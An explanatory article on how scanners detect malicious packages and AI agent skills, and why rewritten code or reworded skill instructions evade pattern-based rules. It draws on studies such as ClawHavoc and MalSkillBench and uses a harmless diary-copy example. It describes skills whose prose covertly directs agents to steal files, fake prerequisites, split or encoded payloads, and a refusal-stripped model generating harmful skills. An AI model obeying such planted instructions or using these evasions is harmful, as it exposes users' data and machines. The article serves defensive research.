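# Detecting harmful code after it has been rewritten to look different

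## What does a scanner look for, and what does rewriting leave unchanged?

Malicious-package detection means inspecting third-party software before installation to keep out anything that would steal data, hand control of the machine to a stranger or do other deliberate damage. A scanner inspects each package and passes or blocks it. Scanners have always been vulnerable to rewriting, because most judge a package's text, while the harm depends on what the package does when it runs. A programmer can write the same behaviour in many ways, so an attacker whose payload (the part that does the harm) is blocked can reword it, restructure it or move it to another file, and try again. Virus writers and antivirus companies have fought over this for decades. Since October 2025, the problem has extended to a new kind of software for AI agents, written partly in code and partly in plain English.

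### Packages, skills and registries

A software package is a bundle of code that a developer publishes for others to reuse. JavaScript programmers get most of their packages from npm, and Python programmers get most of theirs from PyPI. Both are registries, public catalogues from which a single command downloads and installs a package. Installing a package can also run code. For example, a Python package may include a setup script that runs before the user calls any of the package's functions.

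An agent skill is a folder of instructions and other resources for an AI agent, a program in which a language model carries out tasks by running commands, editing files and calling online services. Agent Skills' *Specification* requires only that the folder contain a file named SKILL.md, which starts with a name and description, followed by instructions in ordinary prose. The folder may also hold scripts, reference documents and other resources. At startup, an agent loads only the name and description of each installed skill, about 100 tokens apiece (a token is a word or part of one). It loads the full instructions when a task matches the description, and opens scripts and reference files only when the task requires them. A harmful line can therefore be in a file that the agent doesn't open until a particular task requires it.

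*Do Not Mention This to the User* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) notes that an installed skill's scripts "execute with full user privileges", so they can read, change or delete anything the user can. Unit 42, the threat-research group at Palo Alto Networks, adds that a malicious skill can act through services where the agent is already logged in. The attacker needs no flaw in the operating system, because the user has installed the skill.

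Ordinary packages and skills can carry the same payload. *MalSkillBench* (Guo, Jia and colleagues, 2026), a collection of harmful skills for testing scanners, describes a PyPI package and a skill posing as a calculator that contain nearly identical code, which gives the attacker a command line on the victim's machine. The two differ in the address the code contacts, the file that holds it and when it starts. The package's code starts at installation, and the skill's starts when the agent tries to do arithmetic.

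The ClawHavoc campaign targeted ClawHub, the public registry for a self-hosted agent named OpenClaw. Antiy's *ClawHavoc* dates the campaign's discovery to 1 February 2026. Koi, the security company that found it, audited all 2,857 skills then on the registry. Koi's *ClawHavoc* (2026) reports 341 malicious ones, 335 of them apparently from a single campaign. They posed as tools such as wallet trackers and video summarisers, and their documentation told the user to download and run a "prerequisite", which was the malware. By 16 February the count of malicious skills had reached 824, and the registry had grown past 10,700 skills. When VirusTotal, a service that runs files through many antivirus engines, examined one skill of this type, no engine flagged it. VirusTotal's *From Automation to Infection* (2026) reports that the package held almost no code and that the harm was in the setup instructions.

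ClawHub began scanning its skills within days, and *OpenClaw Adds VirusTotal Scanning to AI Agent Marketplace* (Underhill, 2026) links this step to the reports of hundreds of malicious skills. In the procedure the OpenClaw team published, the registry computes a fingerprint of each new bundle and looks it up in VirusTotal's database. If the database has no verdict, a language model goes through the whole package and summarises what it does. The registry automatically approves skills judged benign, adds a warning to suspicious ones, and blocks downloads of malicious ones. The check has to come before installation because an installed skill already has the user's privileges. It also has to be automatic because registries can be very large. *Demystifying Detectors Guarding Agent Skill Hubs* (Yang, Ying and colleagues, 2026) reports more than four million skill files on SkillsMP, another registry.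 OpenClaw warns that scanning is "not a silver bullet", since a harmful request in natural language will not match any virus signature.

### Three ways to judge a package

A pattern-based scanner applies fixed rules. A rule may match a string of text, a pattern in the syntax tree (the structure a compiler extracts from source code), or a data flow, such as a path from a password file to an outside server.

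An LLM-based scanner gives a large language model the package's contents and asks whether the package is malicious. It can consider what the package is supposed to do, which a fixed rule seldom can.

Both of these are static analysis, which examines the package as written. Dynamic analysis runs the package in an isolated environment and records which files it opens and which servers it contacts.

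Liu and colleagues used all of these in one study. They searched 98,380 skills from two registries with 14 patterns and used a language model to go through the prose, which left 4,287 candidates. They ran every candidate in an isolated container stocked with fake passwords and keys, and 762 did something suspicious. Two of the researchers then examined those by hand and confirmed 157 as malicious.

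Yang and colleagues re-examined the 157 skills labelled malicious, asking separately whether each was designed to compromise its user and whether it could cause damage. They kept the label for 95, reclassified 34 as benign, and found the rest either risky without bad intent or impossible to classify. Much of the difficulty in classifying skills comes from dual-use operations, which are legitimate in one package and harmful in another. *SkillSentry* (Li, Ying and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a program that connects to an online service and must read the access token it was given. A document formatter that searches for access tokens and sends them elsewhere performs much the same operations, but it is stealing the tokens.

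According to Li and colleagues, a useful verdict must establish that the behaviour occurs, that the skill causes it, and that the advertised task does not require it. Rewriting the code helps an attacker because it changes the text that a static scanner analyses without affecting any of these conditions.

### What has to stay the same

Semantics-preserving rewriting is a change to the form of code or instructions that leaves their effects the same. For code, "the same" has an exact meaning. Write Obs(P, x) for everything an outside observer could record when program P runs on input x: the text on the screen, the files it writes, the messages it sends over the network. Two programs P and Q are equivalent when

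Obs(P, x) = Obs(Q, x) for every input x.

Whether a rewritten program counts as equivalent to the original does not depend on variable names, comments, the order of functions in a file or, usually, running time. Some definitions of equivalence also allow the two programs to behave differently on inputs that make the original crash or run forever.

Take a harmless stand-in for theft, a script that copies a diary into a folder named "outbox". One version is a single line of Python:

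```python
shutil.copy("diary.txt", "outbox/diary.txt")
```

Another reads the text and writes it out again:

```python
text = open("diary.txt").read()
open("outbox/diary.txt", "w").write(text)
```

Both programs put the same words in the outbox when the file is an ordinary diary. If diary.txt is actually a photograph saved under that name, the one-line version copies it, but the two-line version normally stops with an error because it reads the file as text. Under the strict definition, that one input is enough to make the programs not equivalent.

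The textbook definition requires more than an attacker needs. If h is the harmful effect, the attacker needs only that h occurs in Obs(Q, x) for the inputs that victims are likely to supply. The rewritten program may lose features, print other messages, fail on odd files or gain a hundred lines of unrelated code. *AsmRAG* (2026), a paper on detecting malware in compiled programs, gives a formal definition that falls between the textbook definition and the attacker's requirement. It describes a program by its traces, which are sequences of observable events such as writes to memory and requests to the operating system. A rewrite is valid if every trace of the original malware has a matching trace in the new version. The new version may therefore do extra things, but it must also preserve the traces in which nothing harmful happens, which an attacker doesn't need.

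The looser requirement gives attackers more room than "semantics-preserving" suggests. It also means that anyone testing scanners has to check whether rewritten programs still work. No algorithm can decide, for every pair of programs, whether they are equivalent, so researchers run tests before and after the rewrite. *Hardening JavaScript Programs against LLM-Based Vulnerability Detection* (2026) used 10,062 test cases, all of which the original programs passed, and found that some rewriting tools change behaviour. Programs rewritten by one of these tools ran slightly faster than the originals, partly because some failed early. If rewriting has broken a harmful package, a scanner that does not flag it has not missed an attack, but a study that skips the check will count it as a miss.

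It is harder to say what rewriting leaves unchanged when instructions are in prose, because English has no formal rule that determines what effects each sentence will have on an agent. Suppose one skill tells the agent, "When you have finished, copy diary.txt into the outbox folder," and another, "Before closing the task, check that the outbox holds an up-to-date copy of the diary." A person would take these as the same request. An agent might carry out both, or carry out the first and ask the user about the second, and it might act differently tomorrow. The only workable meaning of "the same" is that the agent does the same thing, which depends on the model, the task and some chance. Measuring how often this happens takes repeated runs.

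Guo and colleagues generated candidate harmful skills, had a real coding agent use each one inside an isolated container, and kept those whose intended behaviour they could confirm, allowing up to three further attempts at a candidate that failed. Of the candidates with harmful code, 94.5% passed, compared with 75.8% of those that relied on harmful prose. Prose that told the agent to perform a concrete operation, such as sending off a file, passed more often (88.2%) than prose meant to change the agent's role, goals or answers (72.0%).

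The figure for prose is probably too high. The check also accepted cases in which the agent recognised the planted instruction and refused it, because the skill was still malicious. That is sensible for a test of scanners, but it means that fewer than 75.8% of the prose attacks would have worked on that agent. The evidence is also weaker for prose than for code. Harmful code leaves a record of files opened and servers contacted, whereas for many of the prose cases a second language model had to judge from the agent's replies whether the agent's behaviour had changed.

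### Counting hits and false alarms

Four numbers recur in every study of scanners, and one small example is enough to define them. Suppose a scanner examines 100 harmful and 100 harmless packages, with these results:

| | Flagged | Passed |
|---|---|---|
| 100 harmful packages | 80 (true positives) | 20 (false negatives) |
| 100 harmless packages | 10 (false positives) | 90 (true negatives) |

Recall is the share of harmful packages that the scanner flags, here 80 of 100, or 80%. The false-positive rate (FPR) is the share of harmless packages that it flags, 10 of 100, or 10%. Precision is the share of flagged packages that are harmful: 80 of 90, or 88.9%. F1 combines precision and recall in a single figure, their harmonic mean, which stays close to the lower of the two:

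F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall) = 84.2%.

On a test set of 100 harmful and 100 harmless packages, a scanner that flags everything has a recall of 100%, an FPR of 100% and a precision of 50%. Its F1 is 2 × 0.5 × 1 / 1.5, or 66.7%. A scanner that catches 50 of the harmful packages and raises no false alarms has a precision of 100%, a recall of 50% and the same F1. A registry could use the second scanner but not the first, which flags packages without examining them.

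F1 cannot tell them apart because its formula leaves out true negatives, the harmless packages that a scanner correctly lets through. Recall alone is worse because it also ignores false alarms. Some tools in use come close to flagging everything. Guo and colleagues tested security tools from neighbouring fields on skills, and the worst raised false alarms on 3,979 of 4,000 harmless ones.

Precision and F1 also depend on the share of harmful packages in the test set, while recall and FPR do not. Yang and colleagues tested scanners on 886 malicious and 591 benign skills, a mix on which flagging everything would give an F1 of 75.0%. One rule-based scanner in their study, skillscan-security, scored about two points higher, at 77.1%, while flagging half of the benign skills. Precision falls in a real registry, where harmful packages are rare. When *MalSkills* (2026) applied its detector to about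 150,000 published skills, manual review confirmed 400 of the 620 flagged, a lower precision than the detector had reached on a balanced test set.

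## In what ways can harmful code be rewritten and still do the same harm?

An attacker can change the wording of a package's instructions, how its code looks, how its code works, which file holds the payload, or how the payload is stored. One rewritten package can combine several of these changes. Li and colleagues, who tested SkillSentry on rewritten harmful skills, divide the changes more coarsely into those affecting instructions, program structure and payload placement. Program structure should be split into how the code looks and how it works, because reformatting a line takes far less effort than redesigning the code. A payload that the package rebuilds only when it runs should also be a separate class.

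### One harmless script, rewritten five ways

Take the one-line diary script again:

```python
shutil.copy("diary.txt", "outbox/diary.txt")
```

Suppose a toy scanner flags a package only if a line in one of its files contains both "copy" and "diary.txt". It would catch the line "copy diary.txt to outbox". A successful rewrite must avoid being flagged and still put the diary's text in the outbox.

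A skill may describe the copying in prose instead of code. If SKILL.md contains the instruction "copy diary.txt into the outbox folder", the toy rule flags the line. The indirect version, which asks for an up-to-date copy of the diary, passes because it never gives the file name. The same request can be completely reworded, or even translated into another language.

Renaming and reformatting change the appearance of code:

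```python
shutil.copy(
    "diary.txt",
    "outbox/diary.txt",
)
```

Splitting a call across several lines doesn't change what Python does, but words that were on the same line may now be on different ones. Renaming a variable from `diary_path` to `a1` also makes no difference to Python, though it removes a clue for a human reader. Comments can be deleted, or replaced with ones that describe some other program. None of these changes affects the calls, the data they handle or the order in which they run.

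Restructuring changes how the program does its work:

```python
name = "diary" + ".txt"
with open("outbox/" + name, "w") as out:
    for line in open(name):
        out.write(line)
```

The text "copy" and "diary.txt" no longer appears in the program. It uses a different sequence of operations and stores the file's name differently, but it still opens the diary and puts a file with the same words in the outbox.

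Splitting or moving the payload can make each file look harmless. A settings file might contain only the text "diary.txt", while a script copies whatever files the settings name. The toy rule flags neither file, because "copy" appears in one and "diary.txt" in the other. In a skill, the payload can be split between prose and code. Guo and colleagues built a "mixed" class of harmful skills in which SKILL.md tells the agent to prepare a file and a script then uses that file to complete the harm. When they ran these candidates, 91.9% worked, close to the rate for harmful code alone. The harm occurs only if every part arrives and the parts run in the right order.

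The payload can also stay unreadable until the package runs. The script could store the file name as "ejbsz.uyu", with each letter moved one place along the alphabet, and move the letters back just before copying. A programmer could also store the whole script as a block of compressed data that a short loader unpacks and runs. The source code then shows a loader and some meaningless characters, but the program opens the same files as before.

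*Unveiling Malicious Logic* (2025), a taxonomy of malicious Python code, separates payloads disguised by computation, by encoding and by encryption. An encoding such as Base64, which writes arbitrary data as ordinary letters and digits, can be reversed without a key, but encryption needs one, and the key can be kept outside the package. *Backstabber's Knife Collection* (2020), a review of attacks through open-source packages, describes an npm package called flatmap-stream whose decryption key was the short description of the one package it targeted, so the harmful code was decrypted only when that package used flatmap-stream.

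A package may also leave out the payload and contain only the code needed to fetch it from an outside server, as *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Malicious Third-Party Dependencies* (Ladisa, Sahin and colleagues, 2023) describes. The attacker can then change or withdraw the payload at any time, so whether the package does the same thing as an earlier version depends on what the server sends that day.

Disguised code is common in malicious packages, though much of the disguise is simple. *Backstabber's Knife Collection* found obfuscation (deliberate changes that make code harder to understand) in 49% of the malicious packages it examined, most often an encoding. *Journey to the Center of Software Supply Chain Attacks* (2023) found that a small fraction of its packages used encrypted code or custom encodings. It considers encoded or encrypted code a good sign of malice because open-source packages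 have few legitimate reasons for it. *DONAPI* (Huang, Wang and colleagues, 2024), a study of npm packages, is more cautious because many honest developers also transform their code to make it smaller or to protect their intellectual property. The two positions are compatible because shortened code is routine in JavaScript, whereas an encrypted block in a small Python utility is hard to explain.

### Two published taxonomies

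*A Systematic Study of Code Obfuscation Against LLM-based Vulnerability Detection* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2025) sorts rewrites into three classes by the part of the program they change, with 11 subcategories and 19 techniques. Layout rewrites change names, comments and formatting, swap equivalent constructions, or put passages in a second programming language. Data flow rewrites change how a program encodes, groups and accesses its data. Control flow rewrites change the order in which it executes, for example by adding branches that never run or by flattening the program into separate blocks with a central loop that picks the next one. Virtualisation goes furthest, replacing the code with instructions for a custom interpreter bundled with the program.

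The same taxonomy rates each technique by how much it complicates the program, how hard it is to reverse and how much overhead it adds when the program runs. Renaming adds no overhead and is "one-way", since the old names are no longer in the program. Replacing one kind of loop with another also adds no overhead, but is trivial to reverse.

Ladisa and colleagues describe techniques found in malicious packages. Data obfuscation changes how strings such as web addresses and commands appear in the source. Static code transformation changes the code itself, and the result runs without further modification. Dynamic code transformation encodes, compresses or encrypts the code, which the package restores when it runs.

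Montaruli, Compagna and colleagues (2025), in *One Detector Fits All*, adopted this scheme to test scanners for Python packages. They used only data obfuscation and static code transformation, because their detector analyzes packages without running them. Their six transformations include splitting strings, renaming, inserting useless code and calling the same function with different but equivalent syntax.

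The two taxonomies classify the same changes differently:

| Change to the diary example | Obfuscation study (Li and colleagues) | Ladisa and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| A variable gets a new name | Layout | Static code transformation |
| A `while` loop replaces a `for` loop | Layout | Static code transformation |
| The script gains a branch that never runs | Control flow | Static code transformation |
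| "diary" + ".txt" replaces the full file name | Data flow | Data obfuscation |
| The script becomes compressed data, unpacked at run time | No listed technique | Dynamic code transformation |
| SKILL.md words the request differently | No class | No class |

Neither scheme covers the instructions in a skill, because both concern code. The obfuscation study includes comments, but a computer ignores those, whereas an agent acts on the prose in SKILL.md. The study also rewrites one file at a time, so it doesn't cover a payload scattered across files or packages. Ladisa and colleagues do describe payloads scattered across a package's dependencies, the other packages it installs. A scanner that withstands every technique in one of these lists may still not have been tested on a reworded instruction or a divided payload.

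### Checking that the harm survives

The most direct way to check that a payload has survived rewriting is to run both versions under the same conditions and compare their effects. This is easy for the diary script, because a tester can empty the outbox before running each version and then look at what it contains.

A skill is harder to check because the agent might produce the same effect without it. SkillSentry therefore runs each task from the same starting state with and without the skill, then removes the effects that both runs share. It counts only completed effects, not failed commands or the agent's own account of what it did. If a run never reaches the suspected behaviour, SkillSentry records the test as unresolved instead of calling the skill safe. Li and colleagues designed this procedure to detect harmful skills, but the same comparison could show whether a rewritten skill still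 has the same effects as the original.

A test run shows only what code does under the conditions of that run. If the diary script copies the file only on Fridays, a test on Tuesday can't distinguish it from a harmless script. In *Cloak and Detonate*, Ji, Xu and colleagues (2026) ran into this problem with 703 malicious skills that Guo and colleagues had collected from public sources. They could use only 622, because the others had no effect that a single Linux test environment could reproduce. Their runtime detector then missed some of the 622, most often because the agent read the harmful instruction but did not carry it out. Other missed skills needed a server or an account that the test did not supply. If a rewritten skill does nothing, the rewriting may have broken it, the agent may have ignored it, or the server it needs may no longer exist. The only way to separate these explanations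 is to run the original several times in the same environment.

How much a successful run proves depends on which behaviours the researchers require. Guo and colleagues added a skill to their benchmark if it showed at least one of its expected behaviours. Two reviewers then examined 300 of the added skills and agreed that all were malicious. Requiring one behaviour is enough for a benchmark of harmful skills, but it can't show that a rewrite preserved everything the original did. A skill that originally stole three files would still pass if the rewritten version stole only one.

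A test suite compares a program's results with the expected ones for a list of inputs, so it can miss changes in behaviour on other inputs. Montaruli and colleagues argue that their transformations preserve behaviour by design, because they rely on features of Python that are equivalent by definition. They supported this with unit tests, which check small pieces of code separately, and by verifying some real malicious packages. This is good evidence for each transformation alone, but weaker evidence for a particular package after an automated search has applied many transformations together.

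Honarvar, Coppock and colleagues (2026), in *Capture the Flags*, could test more exactly whether rewritten code still worked, because they were rewriting security puzzles and not malware. In a capture-the-flag challenge, a program contains a deliberate weakness, and anyone who exploits it recovers a secret string, the flag. The researchers made 24 versions of each challenge, counting the original, by renaming, padding and obfuscating its code. They then checked that the challenge's known solution worked on every version, and dropped challenges they could not check automatically. This shows that the weakness can still be exploited in the same way, which is close to what an attacker needs, but not that the rest of the program behaves as before. Malware rarely comes with a known solution, so a tester would have to define an equivalent, such as a dummy file arriving at a dummy server.

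A faster check, which doesn't run the code, searches the rewritten package for strings that the payload needs, such as a web address, a file path or part of a command. Ji and colleagues required their rewriting system to keep a fixed set of these strings and undid any edit that lost one. The check can run after every edit, but a string can be present without being used. If a rewrite of the diary script deletes the copying line and leaves a comment that mentions "diary.txt" and "outbox", a search finds both strings in a program that copies nothing. A simple search for "diary.txt" can also miss a working script that stores the name as "ejbsz.uyu".

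For skills, researchers can also measure whether an agent still completes its tasks. Ji and colleagues tested two production agents, OpenAI's Codex and Anthropic's Claude Code, on SkillsBench, a set of 87 tasks that each require several skills. They gave the agents the original skills and versions rewritten in two ways. The agents completed roughly half of the tasks with the originals. Rewriting caused no statistically detectable loss for either agent, and the agents' sequences of steps remained similar. The researchers do not claim that rewriting strictly preserved the skills' usefulness.

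The largest change on SkillsBench was a rise of about ten percentage points in Claude Code's success rate, which the researchers found to be within statistical noise. The test would therefore probably have missed a loss of similar size. More importantly, SkillsBench measures whether skills help agents with legitimate work, so a skill's score could stay the same even if the hidden theft inside it stopped working. A separate experiment in the same paper gives better evidence that the attacks survived. A detector that judges skills by their effects flagged rewritten attacks about as often as the originals and seldom flagged harmless skills rewritten in the same ways.

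### How cheap language models have made rewriting

Harmful code can be rewritten automatically without a language model. Montaruli and colleagues combined hand-written transformations with a search program that kept adjusting a package to lower a detector's score. Honarvar and colleagues used a code-editing library and an obfuscator that anyone can download. Ji and colleagues applied an automated framework to 1,613 malicious skills from ClawHub, and most of the rewritten versions passed most of the scanners they tried.

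The transformations of Montaruli and colleagues and of Honarvar and colleagues work on Python, and both teams say that other languages would need further engineering. The obfuscation study avoided that work by prompting one general-purpose model, OpenAI's GPT-4o, to rewrite the code. The model rewrote 565 files in four languages (Python, C, C++ and Solidity, a language for blockchain contracts), producing 12 versions of each, or about 6,800 files in all.

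The number of rewritten files is weak evidence of how many still worked. The study describes no test in its experimental setup that the programs kept their behaviour, and a language model can drop a line or alter a condition during a rewrite. The files also contained accidental security flaws rather than deliberate payloads, so a careless rewrite could have repaired the flaw it was supposed to preserve. The study is still good evidence that a model can easily produce varied code in several languages.

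Guo and colleagues ran the harmful skills their language model produced, but the model wrote new ones based on known attacks rather than rewriting existing ones. Of 3,757 candidates, 3,214 (85.6%) eventually passed. The model was a version of Qwen3.5-35B modified to remove its tendency to refuse harmful requests, and it was small enough for the researchers to run on their own machines. They report that a model with its safety training intact refused most requests for harmful code. Refusals may stop a casual attacker who relies on a commercial chatbot, but they do little to stop someone who can run a modified model.

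Language models probably make the most difference in rewriting prose. An ordinary obfuscator can rename a variable, but it cannot turn "copy diary.txt into the outbox folder" into a natural request to keep the outbox up to date. A language model can do this in seconds and in many languages. However, the lower success rate of Guo and colleagues' prose attacks suggests that more of these attempts will fail.

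These experiments show what a model can do but don't measure how often attackers use one. Among the 703 malicious skills that Guo and colleagues collected, 86.3% used the same trick, a fake prerequisite, and 81% came from two accounts. This suggests that attackers were copying a template that still worked. However, the collection started with skills that someone had already reported and then added others from the same accounts, so it would tend to miss any that rewriting had successfully hidden.

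## Why do pattern-based scanners miss the rewritten version?

A pattern-based scanner misses a rewritten package when none of its rules matches the new version. How much rewriting a rule withstands depends on the kind of feature it looks for.

### From text strings to data flows

The simplest rule flags any package with a file that contains the literal string "diary.txt". It catches the one-line diary script, even if an attacker spreads the call over several lines or renames a variable, because the file name stays intact. It fails if the script splits the name in two or stores it with each letter shifted by one, as "ejbsz.uyu".

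A regular expression describes a set of strings instead of a single one, so it can allow for different spacing or punctuation. YARA, a rule language that Victor Alvarez of VirusTotal developed for malware analysts, combines literal strings, regular expressions and raw bytes with a logical condition. A YARA rule for the diary script might be:

```
rule diary_copy
{
    strings:
        $call = /copy\s*\(\s*["']diary\.txt["']/
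        $dest = "outbox"
    condition:
        $call and $dest
}
```

Here `\s*` matches any amount of white space, including line breaks, and `["']` matches either kind of quotation mark, so the rule flags the script however its author lays it out. But it misses a script that imports the copying function under the name `duplicate`, because "copy" no longer comes just before the bracket.

A syntax-tree rule ignores layout altogether. A parser, the component that works out a program's grammar, turns the one-line script into a structure like this:

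```
call
  function:         shutil.copy
  first argument:   "diary.txt"
  second argument:  "outbox/diary.txt"
```

The tree does not record line breaks, spacing or comments, so a rule for "a call to `shutil.copy` whose first argument is `diary.txt`" still matches when any of these change. If the tool tracks imports, it also recognises the function under a new name. But the rule misses the restructured script, which uses a loop and never calls `shutil.copy`. The rule's author can add a rule for the loop, but the next variant may need another.

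A data-flow rule doesn't depend on which function does the copying. The rule's author names a source, here the contents of diary.txt, and a sink, here any file in the outbox. The analyser marks data from the source as tainted, passes the mark on whenever the program assigns or transforms that data, and reports any tainted data that reaches the sink. In the restructured script, the analyser joins "diary" and ".txt", marks the opened file, passes the mark to each line and finds those lines being written to the outbox.

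The trace stops where the analyser can't determine what a value is or where it goes. If the script takes the file name from a settings file, the analyser has to connect the two files to detect that the script opens the diary. If SKILL.md contains an instruction for the agent to copy the diary, there may be no code to trace.

The table shows the results of applying the four rules to eight versions of the diary example, assuming that the two structural tools track imports and join fixed strings but do not decode text or follow values between files.

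| Version | Literal string | YARA rule | Syntax tree | Data flow |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original line | Flagged | Flagged | Flagged | Flagged |
| Call spread over several lines | Flagged | Flagged | Flagged | Flagged |
| Copying function imported under a new name | Flagged | Missed | Flagged | Flagged |
| Restructured as a loop, with the file name in two pieces | Missed | Missed | Missed | Flagged |
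| File name in a settings file | Flagged | Missed | Missed | Missed |
| File name stored as "ejbsz.uyu" | Missed | Missed | Missed | Missed |
| Prose: "copy diary.txt into the outbox folder" | Flagged | Missed | Missed | Missed |
| Prose that asks for an up-to-date copy of the diary | Missed | Missed | Missed | Missed |

The literal string rule is the crudest of these, but it flags the most versions because it requires the least to match. It would also flag any legitimate diary program that saves its entries under that name.

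### Narrow rules and broad rules

If a programmer can write each of a payload's ten steps in five ways, the payload has 5¹⁰, or about 9.8 million, versions with the same effect. A rule that specifies the form of all ten steps matches only one version. Each added rule of this kind covers one more, and an attacker needs just one that no rule covers.

A broader rule could instead require only the features that many versions share. To cover nearly every Python version of the diary theft, a rule could flag any script that reads one file and writes another, but it would also flag backup programs, photo organisers and file converters.

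Data-flow rules involve the same choice. When the analyser can't tell whether a value is sensitive, it must either assume that it is and raise more false alarms, or assume that it isn't and miss attacks. *On the Limits of Information Flow Techniques* (2008) gives the example of a method for detecting bots, programs that take orders from a remote attacker. The method flags a program when network data influences its security-critical requests to the operating system. If the analyser treats every possible influence as real, it has to flag every program that communicates over the network.

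Scanners for agent skills also have to choose between missing attacks and blocking harmless skills. Yang and colleagues examined one rule that reports network access a skill hasn't declared. It matched 48.3% of the malicious skills and 29.3% of the benign ones. At the rule's current severity, a match does not block a skill. Raising the severity would stop more attacks but also block more than a quarter of the benign skills.

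### Viruses that rewrote themselves

Early antivirus products searched files for signatures, which were byte sequences from known viruses. Virus writers responded by encrypting the body of the virus and adding a short routine to decrypt it at run time. The encrypted body no longer matched, but the decryption routine was the same in every copy, so scanners could use it as the signature instead. A polymorphic virus avoids this by also changing the decryption routine each time it spreads. Mark Washburn wrote the first known example, 1260, in 1990.

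By November 1996, there were more than 10,000 viruses for DOS, then a common operating system for personal computers, according to *Virus Antivirus Coevolution*. The article says the viruses became more sophisticated partly because each improvement in antivirus detection led virus writers to invent new ways to hide them.

Antivirus companies could detect polymorphic viruses by emulation, running the suspect file in a simulated computer until it decrypted itself, then searching the result for the known signature. That works as long as the decrypted body is always the same. A metamorphic virus also rewrites its body, so its copies may not share a signature even after decryption. In Simile, a Windows virus from March 2002, the rewriting system made up about 90% of the code.

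In *Static Analysis of Executables to Detect Malicious Patterns* (2003), Christodorescu and Jha described detection as a game between people who disguise code and people who strip the disguise away. They tested three commercial virus scanners on disguised code and found the results surprising. In *Testing Malware Detectors* (2004), they used rewriting to generate test cases for three widely used scanners and judged the scanners' resilience "very poor". They also showed that an attacker could exploit these weaknesses to recover the signature a scanner used for a piece of malware. Attackers who target open-source skill scanners don't need to recover signatures this way, because they can read the rules.

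Christodorescu, Jha and colleagues (2005) argued in *Semantics Aware Malware Detection* that pattern-based scanners miss rewritten code because pattern matching is "purely syntactic" and ignores what instructions mean. Their own detector took that meaning into account. In *Limits of Static Analysis for Malware Detection*, Moser, Kruegel and Kirda (2007) showed that attackers could also evade advanced detectors of this type, using a construction that is provably hard for any static analyser. A static detector that matches meaning instead of text is therefore harder to evade by rewriting code, but it is not immune.

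### Why no detector can be right about every program

There is also a mathematical limit on detection. Cohen (1984), in *Cure of Computer Viruses*, argued that no program can correctly identify every virus, and Cohen's *Computer Viruses* (1987) presented his theoretical results in a journal. For Cohen, a virus was a program that infects other programs by modifying them to include a copy of itself, possibly an altered one. The argument works in the same way for the diary example:

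1. Suppose a perfect detector, D, exists. Given the text of any program, D always finishes. It returns "harmful" if the program copies the diary and "harmless" if it does not.
2. Write a program, Q, that runs D on Q's own text. If D returns "harmful", Q stops. If D returns "harmless", Q copies the diary.
3. If D returns "harmful" for Q, then Q stops without copying anything, and D is wrong.
4. If D returns "harmless" for Q, then Q copies the diary, and D is wrong again.
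5. D is wrong about Q whatever it returns, so no perfect detector exists.

Improving D to handle Q doesn't help, because the same construction produces another program that defeats the improved version.

Cohen applied a similar argument to rewriting. Suppose a program E could always decide whether two programs are equivalent. Take two versions of a virus that differ only in one line, where each runs E on the pair. If E returns "equivalent", one version prints 1 and the other prints 0, so they differ. If E returns "different", neither prints anything, so they behave identically. E is wrong in both cases, so no scanner can recognise every rewritten version of a known payload by testing whether the two are equivalent.

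*On the Impossibility of Virus Detection* (Evans, 2017) derives the limit on detection from the halting problem, the question of whether a given program will ever stop. Alan Turing proved in the 1930s that no program can answer this correctly in every case. For any program P, one can build a longer program that runs P and then copies the diary. The longer program reaches the copying step only if P stops, so a perfect diary detector would also solve the halting problem. If P copied the diary itself and then ran forever, the detector would flag the longer program even though P never stops, so Evans redirects all of P's file changes to a temporary area.

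This argument extends beyond viruses and diaries. In 1951, Henry Gordon Rice proved that no program can decide, for every program, whether that program has a given property of behaviour, unless all programs have that property or none do. Cohen's result about viruses is in effect one case of Rice's theorem, with infection as the behaviour. The theorem does not apply to properties of a program's text, such as whether a file contains "diary.txt", which is easy to check. Pattern-based scanners check textual and structural properties because a computer can check them reliably, then treat the results as evidence of behaviour.

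These theorems rule out only a detector that always finishes, always gives a definite verdict and is always right. As Evans points out, they allow one that is right nearly all the time. They also don't determine which mistakes a detector makes, and commercial products fall somewhere between passing everything and flagging everything. Cohen suggested that defenders might tolerate some false alarms and some missed viruses to catch a large number. He also noted that for every virus there is a scheme that detects it, and for every scheme there is a virus that evades it.

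A detector can also avoid wrong verdicts by returning "harmful" or "harmless" only when it has proved the verdict, and "unknown" otherwise. The theorems imply that some programs must then get "unknown", but they don't establish how many. A registry could block these packages or send them to a human reviewer, which would be practical if they were rare but not if they made up half of all submissions.

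Real scanners usually miss simple rewrites because nobody has written a rule for them. A YARA rule misses the renamed copying function, for example, but a slightly better tool finds it. Undecidability guarantees that every scanner that always gives a verdict will be wrong about some programs, but it does not explain most of the misses in the diary table.

Cohen and Evans appear to disagree about whether watching a program run escapes the limit, but they mean different tasks. Cohen asked whether one can tell in advance which inputs will make a program act as a virus, and concluded that precise detection by behaviour is undecidable too. Evans sees no theoretical reason why behavioural detectors could not be perfect, but has in mind a monitor that recognises and stops a forbidden action as it happens, which requires an exact definition of what to forbid.

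### How rules perform on agent skills

Most skill scanners still rely on rules. Of the nine that Ji and colleagues surveyed, five use only rules, three combine rules with a language model, and one uses only a model. The rules include regular expressions, YARA signatures, syntax-tree checks and data-flow tracing.

Yang and colleagues ran four scanners with rules alone on malicious and benign skills that they had not rewritten to evade the scanners. Two of the scanners can also use a language model, and the researchers tested that option with three models.

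| Scanner | Recall, rules only | FPR, rules only | Recall with a language model | FPR with a language model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ClawHub's own rule engine | 7.4% | 0% | – | – |
| Cisco's skill-scanner | 36.1% | 12.0% | 88.1–95.1% | 16.6–17.8% |
| NVIDIA's skillspector | 52.0% | 17.3% | 68.7–94.2% | 7.0–22.2% |
| skillscan-security | 85.1% | 50.4% | – | – |

When the four scanners used only rules, each one that caught more malicious skills also flagged more harmless ones. We would expect this if the scanners differ mainly in how broad their rules are, though four are too few to show that the pattern holds generally. Adding a language model to Cisco's scanner raised recall by more than 50 percentage points and the false positive rate by about five. Better rules might have achieved some of that gain, but none of the four rule sets came close to it.

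Detection rules can closely fit the attacks their authors have already seen and miss others. ClawHub's engine caught 41.2% of the real malicious skills in Guo and colleagues' collection but at most 2% in each of the other six datasets, probably because its rules describe a campaign that ClawHub had already dealt with.

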